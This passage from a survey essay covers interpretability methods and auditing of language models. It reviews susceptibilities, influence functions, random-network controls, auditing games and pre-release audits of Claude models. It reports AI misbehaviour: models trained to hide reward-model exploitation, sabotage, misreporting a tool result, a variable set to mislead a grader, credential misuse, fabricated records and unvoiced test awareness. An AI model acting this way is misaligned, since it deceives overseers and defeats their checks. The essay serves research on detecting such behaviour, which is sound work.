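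Retraining a network for every such change would be hopelessly expensive. A theorem from statistical physics makes it unnecessary, because the response to a small disturbance equals a covariance in the undisturbed system. In simplified form, the susceptibility of a component to one token in its context is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in overall loss when the sampler varies only that component's weights, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the overall loss. Suppose three samples raise the overall loss by 1, 2 and 3 units. If the loss on the token rises by 2, 4 and 6, damaging the head hurts this prediction more than most, and χ is −0.67. If the loss on the token falls by 1, 2 and 3, χ is +1.33, which suggests that the head had been suppressing that token.

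Baker and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, 16 attention heads and no MLPs. They calculated χ for every head on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and looked for the patterns that explained most of the variation. The strongest pattern separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second gave positive values to all five heads that earlier experiments had identified as part of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and negative values to the rest. The same split appeared in four separately trained models. A third pattern partly matched the heads that predict closing brackets but also included a head whose role was unclear.

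In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. They drew a map in which tokens with similar susceptibilities lie close together, and saw repeated sequences separate from other text as the induction circuit formed. The map also had an unexpected protrusion of spaces and line breaks, which they interpret as a sign of a mechanism for counting spaces. The protrusion's prominence depends partly on how the model splits text into tokens. Flattening 16 dimensions into a picture can create false shapes, so they relied only on large features of the map.

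In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues moved to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and obtained 510 clusters from 780,000 tokens in context. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, while different variable names after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder, though one trained on a larger Pythia model. The match shows that the two methods pick out similar patterns in text, but not that the model uses those patterns in its computation.

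Clusters from the small model also remained clustered in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But searching the larger models directly produced only 241–358 clusters. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so Gordon and colleagues suspect sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

### Changing the data on purpose

If susceptibilities show which data affects which behaviour, researchers should be able to work backwards from a desired change to the data that would cause it. *Patterning* (2026) did this in small models, where reweighting the training data sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit.

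In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried it on a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones, and this one preferred long, heavily formatted answers. They calculated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's loss on easy, normal and hard test questions, where the hard questions are those whose better answer has the plainer style. They then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model in the ordinary way.

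Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where the old bias had helped, and overall accuracy barely changed. Reweighting by length alone did far worse. The researchers chose these targets and strengths after trying several on the same benchmark, so the size of the gain was not a blind prediction.

A side effect is better evidence of understanding. Accuracy fell by 44 points on easy questions about requests that the model should answer. The researchers guessed that the model had learned from the length penalty to prefer short refusals. They found a small class of comparisons in which people had rejected a short refusal, and confirmed with another intervention that these comparisons accounted for most of the fall.

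### Influence functions

Influence functions ask a simpler question about data: how would the loss on a test example z′ change if the developers had left out a training example z? Retraining once per example would answer it directly but cost far too much. The estimate, which comes from robust statistics, is

I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The two gradients, ∇ℓ, measure how each example's loss changes with the weights, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. For a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 6 give a score of 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. With 1,000 training examples, leaving out z would raise the loss on z′ by about 1/1,000, or 0.001.

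If the curvature were 0.006, the score would be 1,000. At zero curvature the formula fails, and singular models have such flat directions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the usual fixes change what the formula estimates, and that most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. The effect of removing one example also depends heavily on chance events during retraining.

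*Under the Influence* tests the method by controlled retraining. For instance, the researchers removed every sentence with a reflexive such as "himself" from the training text and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model learned the grammar, the removed sentences had taught it and should have high influence scores. They tested four grammatical patterns and a set of facts on models trained with up to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the grammar or fact being tested, and results varied with the method and the task. In earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, the top 500 documents included one that supported the fact in only 30–55% of cases.

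*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the curvature problem by sampling nearby weights and computing the negative covariance of the two losses, −Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)). Baker and colleagues point out that this quantity is a special case of a susceptibility. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) checked the method against retraining in a toy model before applying it to Pythia models.

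### One number or many

The LLC and susceptibilities use the same sampler but produce very different readings.

| Test | Local learning coefficient | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One number per network or component | One number per component for every token |
| Relevance | Shows that complexity changed, but not which computation changed | Groups text by how components respond; someone still has to name the groups |
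| Truth | Matches known values in linear networks; only comparisons are safe elsewhere | Agrees with known circuits in small models |
| Cost | One sampling run per network or component | A separate run per component, then clustering and labelling |

The second column of readings contains less information than its size suggests. In the model with 3 million weights, the strongest pattern explained 95% of the variation among the heads in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the 16 numbers for each token largely repeat each other. The induction circuit appeared in a pattern that explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and researchers knew that pattern was important because they already knew the circuit.

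### From Bayesian learning to real training

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the loss landscape and ends at one setting of the weights. But the theorems describe how Bayesian learning responds to more data. Garrett Baker accepts in a dialogue with kave, *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, that the theory has no good way of describing the training process. The free-energy formula therefore can't predict which solution a given run will find, unless gradient descent happens to favour the same regions as Bayesian learning.

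Defenders can reply that the instruments need a weaker assumption. An LLC describes the landscape around a network's final weights, regardless of how training reached them. That is enough to measure a finished network, but not to predict the effect of new training data. The main support for such predictions is experimental, and the reward model is the best example so far because the researchers retrained it by ordinary gradient descent.

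### Whether the sampling works

Measurements based on a correct theorem are still wrong if the sampler explores the wrong region. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that the usual proofs that SGLD converges assume gradients that do not grow too fast, which is false even for deep linear networks. The paper compares five samplers on networks with known LLCs. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where many runs broke down, and in a small language model it could return plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that adapts its step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and failed visibly when the step was too large, though nobody has yet explained why it works.

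Daniel Murfet co-wrote all the language-model studies of susceptibilities described above, so an outside test is especially useful. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first used interventions to find a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. Removing the information that the circuit stores about open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had little effect. They then compared LLC estimates for all 144 attention heads and MLPs with the effect of deleting each one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

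Ji and colleagues also found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next correction changed it by about 0.03%. Flat directions still make the LLC much lower than a parameter count would suggest. But subtler shapes, like the w₂⁴ valley, hardly mattered in this test of one model on one artificial task, so a simpler measure of curvature might work as well.

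### Which had to come first

The design of these instruments clearly started from theory. Someone who only watched the loss during training would have had no reason to multiply its average rise by n / log n, or to expect a covariance to predict the effect of new data. The theorem behind susceptibilities is interpretability's closest equivalent to Bragg's equation for crystals, because it connects a pattern of readings to a cause. It is less powerful than Bragg's equation, because a person still has to work out what the members of a cluster of susceptibilities have in common.

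Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001, but the estimator for large networks appeared only in 2023. The estimator needed a sampler from 2011 and works in conditions that no existing proof covers. The checks also depended on older tools, because researchers recognised the induction and bracket heads from having seen them identified earlier by deleting heads one at a time. The mechanism for counting spaces is the clearest case in which a theory-based instrument pointed to something researchers had not noticed, and it comes from a model with 3 million weights.

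## Controlled tests of whether the tools reveal what is there

Researchers usually apply interpretability tools to networks whose workings they don't know, so they can easily mistake a false reading for a discovery. In a controlled test, they use a tool where they already know the answer, or compare it with a method that gets the same answer with less work. The networks tested range from ones that have learned nothing to ones in which researchers have hidden a secret.

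### Readings from untrained networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to respond. A scanner measures many thousands of spots, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 10,000 spots will produce about ten false alarms. One reader raised this worry about Wentworth's advice to measure many things at once.

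*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and that researchers should test their findings on networks with random weights. Such a network has not learned any task, so an explanation of how it does one must be wrong.

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's answer, but some popular kinds failed an early test of whether they do. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, and these maps hardly changed. They resembled drawings of the edges in the photograph, which are the same whatever the network has learned.

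In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers with random weights. The features looked about as readable as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to similar words, so an SAE can find a feature for a word or a topic. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but their readability is poor evidence that they are.

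The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the same analysis on many random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A low p means that random networks seldom match the trained one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each.

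| What the probe reads | Trained network | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, from BERT | Better than guessing at every layer | No detectable difference at any layer |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers score higher |
| The latitude and longitude of named places, from a small Pythia model | Far better than guessing, even before the first layer | The last layers score clearly higher |

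A probe for sentiment may only need to detect words such as "awful", and random layers preserve that information. The probes did succeed, but their success is weak evidence about what BERT had learned to compute. The third result is more encouraging. The random networks kept the trained model's table of token vectors, so the trained layers added information about geography that the table did not contain.

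A network may also do the same thing twice, a problem that random networks don't help with. In an example from the paper, neurons A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Fixing either neuron at 0 doesn't change the output, so the other neuron looks like the whole mechanism. Researchers can show that each neuron matters by setting it alone to 1 when the input is 0, which changes the output to 1. In a large network, though, they don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

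These controls take little compute, since several need no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. The exemption is sensible, but it covers a lot of what researchers do with SAEs and attribution graphs.

### Calibrated readings of single neurons

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds such controls into the instrument. The proposal, from November, returns to reading neurons directly and tries to give each reading a unit and a margin of error. Wilam tested it on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, with 188 elements of the Python language. For the word "for", which begins a loop, the procedure is:

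1. Generate 720 short programs that contain a "for" loop. A program draws the variable names, the nesting and the surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.
2. Generate 720 more in which "for" appears in another role, such as in a comment or a piece of quoted text.
3. Run the model on ordinary code and record how much each neuron usually varies at that kind of position.
4. For each neuron, subtract its average activation on the second set from its average on the first, and divide by its usual variation.
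5. Repeat with newly drawn programs to see how much the result changes.

If a neuron's activation averages 4.5 on loops and 3.5 on other uses of "for", and its usual spread is 0.5, its reading is (4.5 − 3.5) / 0.5 = 2. This means its average activation is two spreads higher on loops than on other uses of the word.

The two draws gave nearly identical lists of readings, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.99 out of 1. In the same network with random weights, the similarity was about 0.71. A reading can therefore be fairly repeatable even when the network has learned nothing, so researchers need the untrained figure to judge the trained one. In another check, Wilam shuffled the labels of the two sets of programs. The real readings were typically about ten times as strong as almost all of the shuffled ones.

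Wilam also deleted the 5% of neurons with the highest readings. For 16 language elements whose grammar determines what comes next, this typically raised the model's loss on the next token by 0.58 bits more than deleting random neurons did. The model therefore probably uses the neurons that the method picks out.

Ordinary probes could not track how the model changed during training because they typically distinguished the two sets of programs with 99.8% accuracy at the first saved checkpoint and 99.9% at the end. The profiles showed finer distinctions. For instance, the uses of "for" in a loop and in a list comprehension (a compact way to build a list) shared only about a quarter of their strongest neurons.

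The method can find only concepts that someone has already named, and the results so far come from one model and one programming language. They also depend on the choice of programs. Changing the mix of names and surrounding code moved a typical profile 2.3 times as far as drawing a new sample of programs did. For eight kinds of statement, including loops, the two sets of programs also differed in the code around the target word, so part of the reading reflects that code. Wilam measures these weaknesses, while most published neuron readings provide no way to measure them.

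### Comparisons with simpler methods

A tool that passes a comparison with random networks can still do worse than a simpler method. SAEs did poorly in three comparisons with simpler methods in 2025. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. For detection, taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept worked better than using SAE features. For steering, prompting the model to write about the concept worked better than every method that changed its activations.

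Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets, including cases with little data or unreliable labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. A team at Google DeepMind found that simple probes recognised harmful requests better than SAE-based ones when the requests differed from the training examples. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

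Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. All three comparisons started with a named concept, and the probes also used labelled examples of it, but an SAE needs neither. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the value of SAEs harder to measure, because a test of discovery needs an answer that is known to someone other than the investigator.

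In these tests, an investigator with a white-box tool (one that reads or changes activations) usually talks to the model as well, and may learn the secret from the conversation. *Pando* (2026) addresses this by using models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. It compares investigators who have each tool with one who has the same conversation and budget but no access to the activations. When the models explained themselves truthfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every white-box method. Otherwise, access to the internals helped only if the tool singled out the features the decision depended on.

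### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a hidden property that other researchers have trained into a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised the best-known one in 2025. They used invented documents to teach a model that the systems scoring chatbots' answers during training, called reward models, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

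Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only chat with the model. It had neither the weights nor the training data, so the game can't show which lack explains its failure. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate.

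*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that games with human players are hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer can't play again. Researchers have increasingly given the tools to AI agents because they can play repeatedly.

### An AI agent with different sets of tools

Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave Marks's model to an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first SAE might therefore have helped mainly by letting the agent search for incriminating text.

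Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage in 2026 by training both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general data only. Their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and had various combinations of the SAE, the NLA and a search tool for training data. To win, the agent had to report that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, so listing the habits alone was not enough.

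| Training data available to the agent | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% wins with NLAs and under 3% without them |
| Pretraining text only | Searching the text worked well by itself, and NLAs added nothing |
| All training data | NLAs raised the win rate, but SAEs did not |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which does not give the number of runs, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the difference. If the agent played 100 times with NLAs and 100 times without, 12 wins against 2 would be unlikely to arise by chance. If it played 25 times each way, 3 wins against none could easily arise by chance.

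In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and ran the NLA on the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned known reward model biases. The SAEs had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

Agents did better with the pretraining text alone than with all the training data. They tended to assume the problem came from the later stages of training, so they searched that data first and missed the invented documents in the pretraining text. When they had only the pretraining text to search, they often found the documents almost immediately. The obstacle was the agents' judgement about where to look, and a better reading of the activations might not have changed that.

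Several choices may have favoured the NLA. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the secret, though auditors of a real model could also start from a copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose to train it on an earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant feature there. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but never the underlying motive. They also changed the grading rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. Even so, the agent failed in at least 85% of its attempts without training data, and NLAs did not help it find many more of the individual habits.

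### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool's result on one target is weak evidence of how it will do on the next. *AuditBench* has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The stronger method also penalised examples of confessions.

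An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate (896 runs each) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
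| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers that the model has to continue after a fixed opening | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's text. Each has a second language model that writes the prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better with the same three techniques than with ordinary chat.

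White-box tools helped only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The agent's average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. It barely changed on models with the same weaker training that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, it was three to four percentage points lower with white-box tools than without them. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

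Results for individual models sometimes differed greatly from the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model praised everything written by Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool exposed this, but when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from Anthropic. The agent followed up that clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

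### When an agent has the evidence and misses the answer

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues first judged each tool by whether its output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well by this standard often failed to help the agent. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

The agent often left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted it. For example, pushing a model's activations towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. Recognising the right explanation is also easier than thinking of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming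 contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A better tool is therefore not enough if its user doesn't know what to do with the output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. They also had to filter the raw SAE and oracle readings several times before the agent could use them, so some of the gap may come from tools whose output still takes too much work to read.

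*AuditBench* also doesn't penalise false accusations. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent has ten guesses, so nine can be wrong without lowering its score. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Random guessing would get all five right only once in 32 attempts. But nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage, and two harmless models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare.

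### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets let researchers compare tools on equal terms, and a success proves that a tool can reveal something a model won't say. But how researchers plant a secret affects how easy it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and had an agent look for them. The more readily a model talked about its bias, the more often the agent found it through conversation alone (correlation 0.79). A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how the target models were trained.

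Training a model on one narrow subject also leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a particular word secret. An investigator can look at the activations where the model begins its answer and pick out any concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. This shortcut doesn't work for ordinary behaviour, because the cause is often a detail in the prompt itself.

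*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on this ordinary kind of behaviour. In one case, a programmer's code contained the function randomNum(max, min), and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because the function multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only one of 30, so the names had caused the error.

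Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases from real conversations, with 30 answers to each version of a prompt. They turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. An AI agent was given the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without an interpretability tool.

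The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
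| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini's score much worse. Making more tool calls, taking more readings per call, and automatically adjusting the instructions overnight did not help. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and the three other researchers had helped develop NLAs, so the negative result is unlikely to come from a lack of effort or goodwill towards the tools.

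The agents did use the readings. In one case, Gemma had to look up Twitch streamers' goals and entered the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and lowered its probability for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32. In another case, the descriptions revealed that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of a piece of code, and the agent raised its probability for the correct claim from 0.25 to 0.72.

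NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant detail of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only three of the 479 true claims had a description stating that the detail caused the behaviour. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If true and false claims are equally common, such a hint gives only about 0.02 bits of information about whether a claim is true, and most of that information was already in the conversation.

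If the agents failed to predict Gemma's behaviour only because they lacked readings, these tools should have helped. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain the causal link, in which case researchers would need tools that examine the weights or trace circuits, such as attribution graphs, which the test did not include. Alternatively, the activations may contain the link, but the tools may fail to reveal it. The test also excluded interventions, because an agent that could edit the prompt could find out the answer directly.

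Defenders of these tools often say their main use is to suggest hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by describing four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain and asking two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Lindsey and colleagues had published one of the four, planning ahead in rhymes, in 2025, so the newer of the two models may have read about it, but the other three results are harder to dismiss. The check did not cover noticing odd behaviour among thousands of conversations, where a tool could still be valuable.

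Auditors most want to know things that editing a prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model secretly suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answer to check against, so they changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely and counted how often NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 referred to a test. Such references were more common in tests than in real use. They also became more common when the researchers pushed the activations towards the idea of being tested, and generally less common when the prompts were made more realistic.

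These results suggest that the NLA tracks something related to suspicion, but they don't show how much suspicion it misses. In a test that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it.

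## Tools in use: audits of released models, software, cost and access

Auditors of a new model, unlike researchers running a controlled test, have no known answer to check their findings against. To find out why the model did something odd, they can combine several tools, search the training data and run further experiments. The most detailed published cases come from Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before it deployed them in 2026.

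### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe the model's activations and found references to Russian in the descriptions of tokens before "vodka". When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" did not explain the switch.

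They then counted the languages the NLA mentioned in five conversations that had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply kept appearing in the descriptions long before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the NLA was not just mentioning languages at random.

This pattern suggested that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Such examples would teach the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers later searched the training data and found examples like this.

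The NLA did not identify those examples, but it gave the researchers a reason to look for them. Finding such a specific fault is good evidence of the cause, although retraining the model without the examples would have been a more direct test. Someone might also have suspected mistranslated data from the replies alone, much as the language models in Karvonen and colleagues' check often guessed causes without an NLA.

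In another case, Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a maths problem although its own working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised a problem with a wrong answer before they used the NLA to investigate.

### A tool that returned the wrong number

Auditors had also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions were to report results accurately, but they also stated that the user could not see the tool's output. Opus might therefore have corrected the answer carelessly or deliberately concealed the conflict.

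The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that number. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its reply, it drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but more on its own. The two interpretability methods work in different ways, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of where 491 came from.

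The graph did not test the claim about deception. That claim depends on certain words not appearing in the earlier descriptions, and NLAs can miss things, as one did in the blackmail test.

### Thinking about the grader

During training, Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader or a trick. A person reading the script would probably have been suspicious without any tool, but the NLA added evidence of a motive.

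Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler version of this behaviour in Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state at a single token of the instructions. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. The edit did not name any number, so it can't have worked simply by making one answer more likely. But small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Claude's public interface.

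### Measuring suspicion that the model does not express

A safety test is most informative if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test may behave differently, and auditors can't rely on it to mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6 as follows:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's side of a conversation.
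2. Have the NLA describe the activation at each one.
3. Ask another language model whether each description refers to a test. Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with its judgement on 97%.
4. Count the whole conversation as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions does.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming, and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure for real conversations on its website was below 1%.

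The 5% threshold is rough. The researchers chose it because 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions (4%) also counted as aware, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the 95% interval for this background rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result of 26% is clearly above the background rate, but 6% or 7% may not be.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the measure relative, not calibrated. The score depends on an arbitrary decision to count a conversation if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model is 20% confident it is in a test, or that it recognises the test a fifth of the time. If each description had the same independent chance of mentioning a test, a score of 26% with 50 tokens would be 6% with 10 tokens and 70% with 200. Auditors can still compare two evaluations measured the same way, or the same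 evaluation before and after a change.

A cheaper approach would be to show the model the conversation afterwards and ask whether it was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against relying on this because the question may lead the model to put together clues it had not used at the time, and because a deceptive model could lie. They accept that a probe might avoid both problems too.

### Internal evidence in release documents

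Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was an early example of a card that included evidence from inside the model. The auditors found representations related to being in a test and suppressed them. Misaligned behaviour then became more common in some tests, which made the model's good test results less reassuring. It did not overturn those results, because the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed lower than or similar to that of earlier Claude models.

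The audit of Mythos Preview used NLAs and SAEs. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the model's system card, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The auditors used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behaviour, which the labels alone can't show.

Interpretability serves as supporting evidence in risk reports, which argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 gives several reasons for thinking that the model did not undermine its own safety assessment, including exploratory interpretability, the model's unreliability on complex tasks, and direct tests of its ability to sabotage work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

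OpenAI relies on its models' behaviour to measure alignment. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches, none of which involves reading activations: fixed tests for known faults, monitoring of training and real use, and AI auditors that search for new faults. The tests in the GPT-6.2 system cards check, for instance, whether an agent gets around restrictions or hides that it failed to finish a task. The AI auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and making up records to replace lost data.

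OpenAI also studied evaluation awareness by comparing models' behavior in tests and in real use, without looking inside the models. Models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it detects a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. This method measures what auditors ultimately care about, but it requires records of real use and does not help with a disaster that has not happened yet.

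Google uses probes, a simpler tool, to detect misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that their research had informed this use. A probe needs very little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already produced, so a company can run it on every conversation.

No company appears to have said publicly that it withheld a model because of what it found in the model's internals. Such findings have mostly helped explain a behaviour, guided a search of the training data or reduced confidence in another test.

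### What outside reviewers can see

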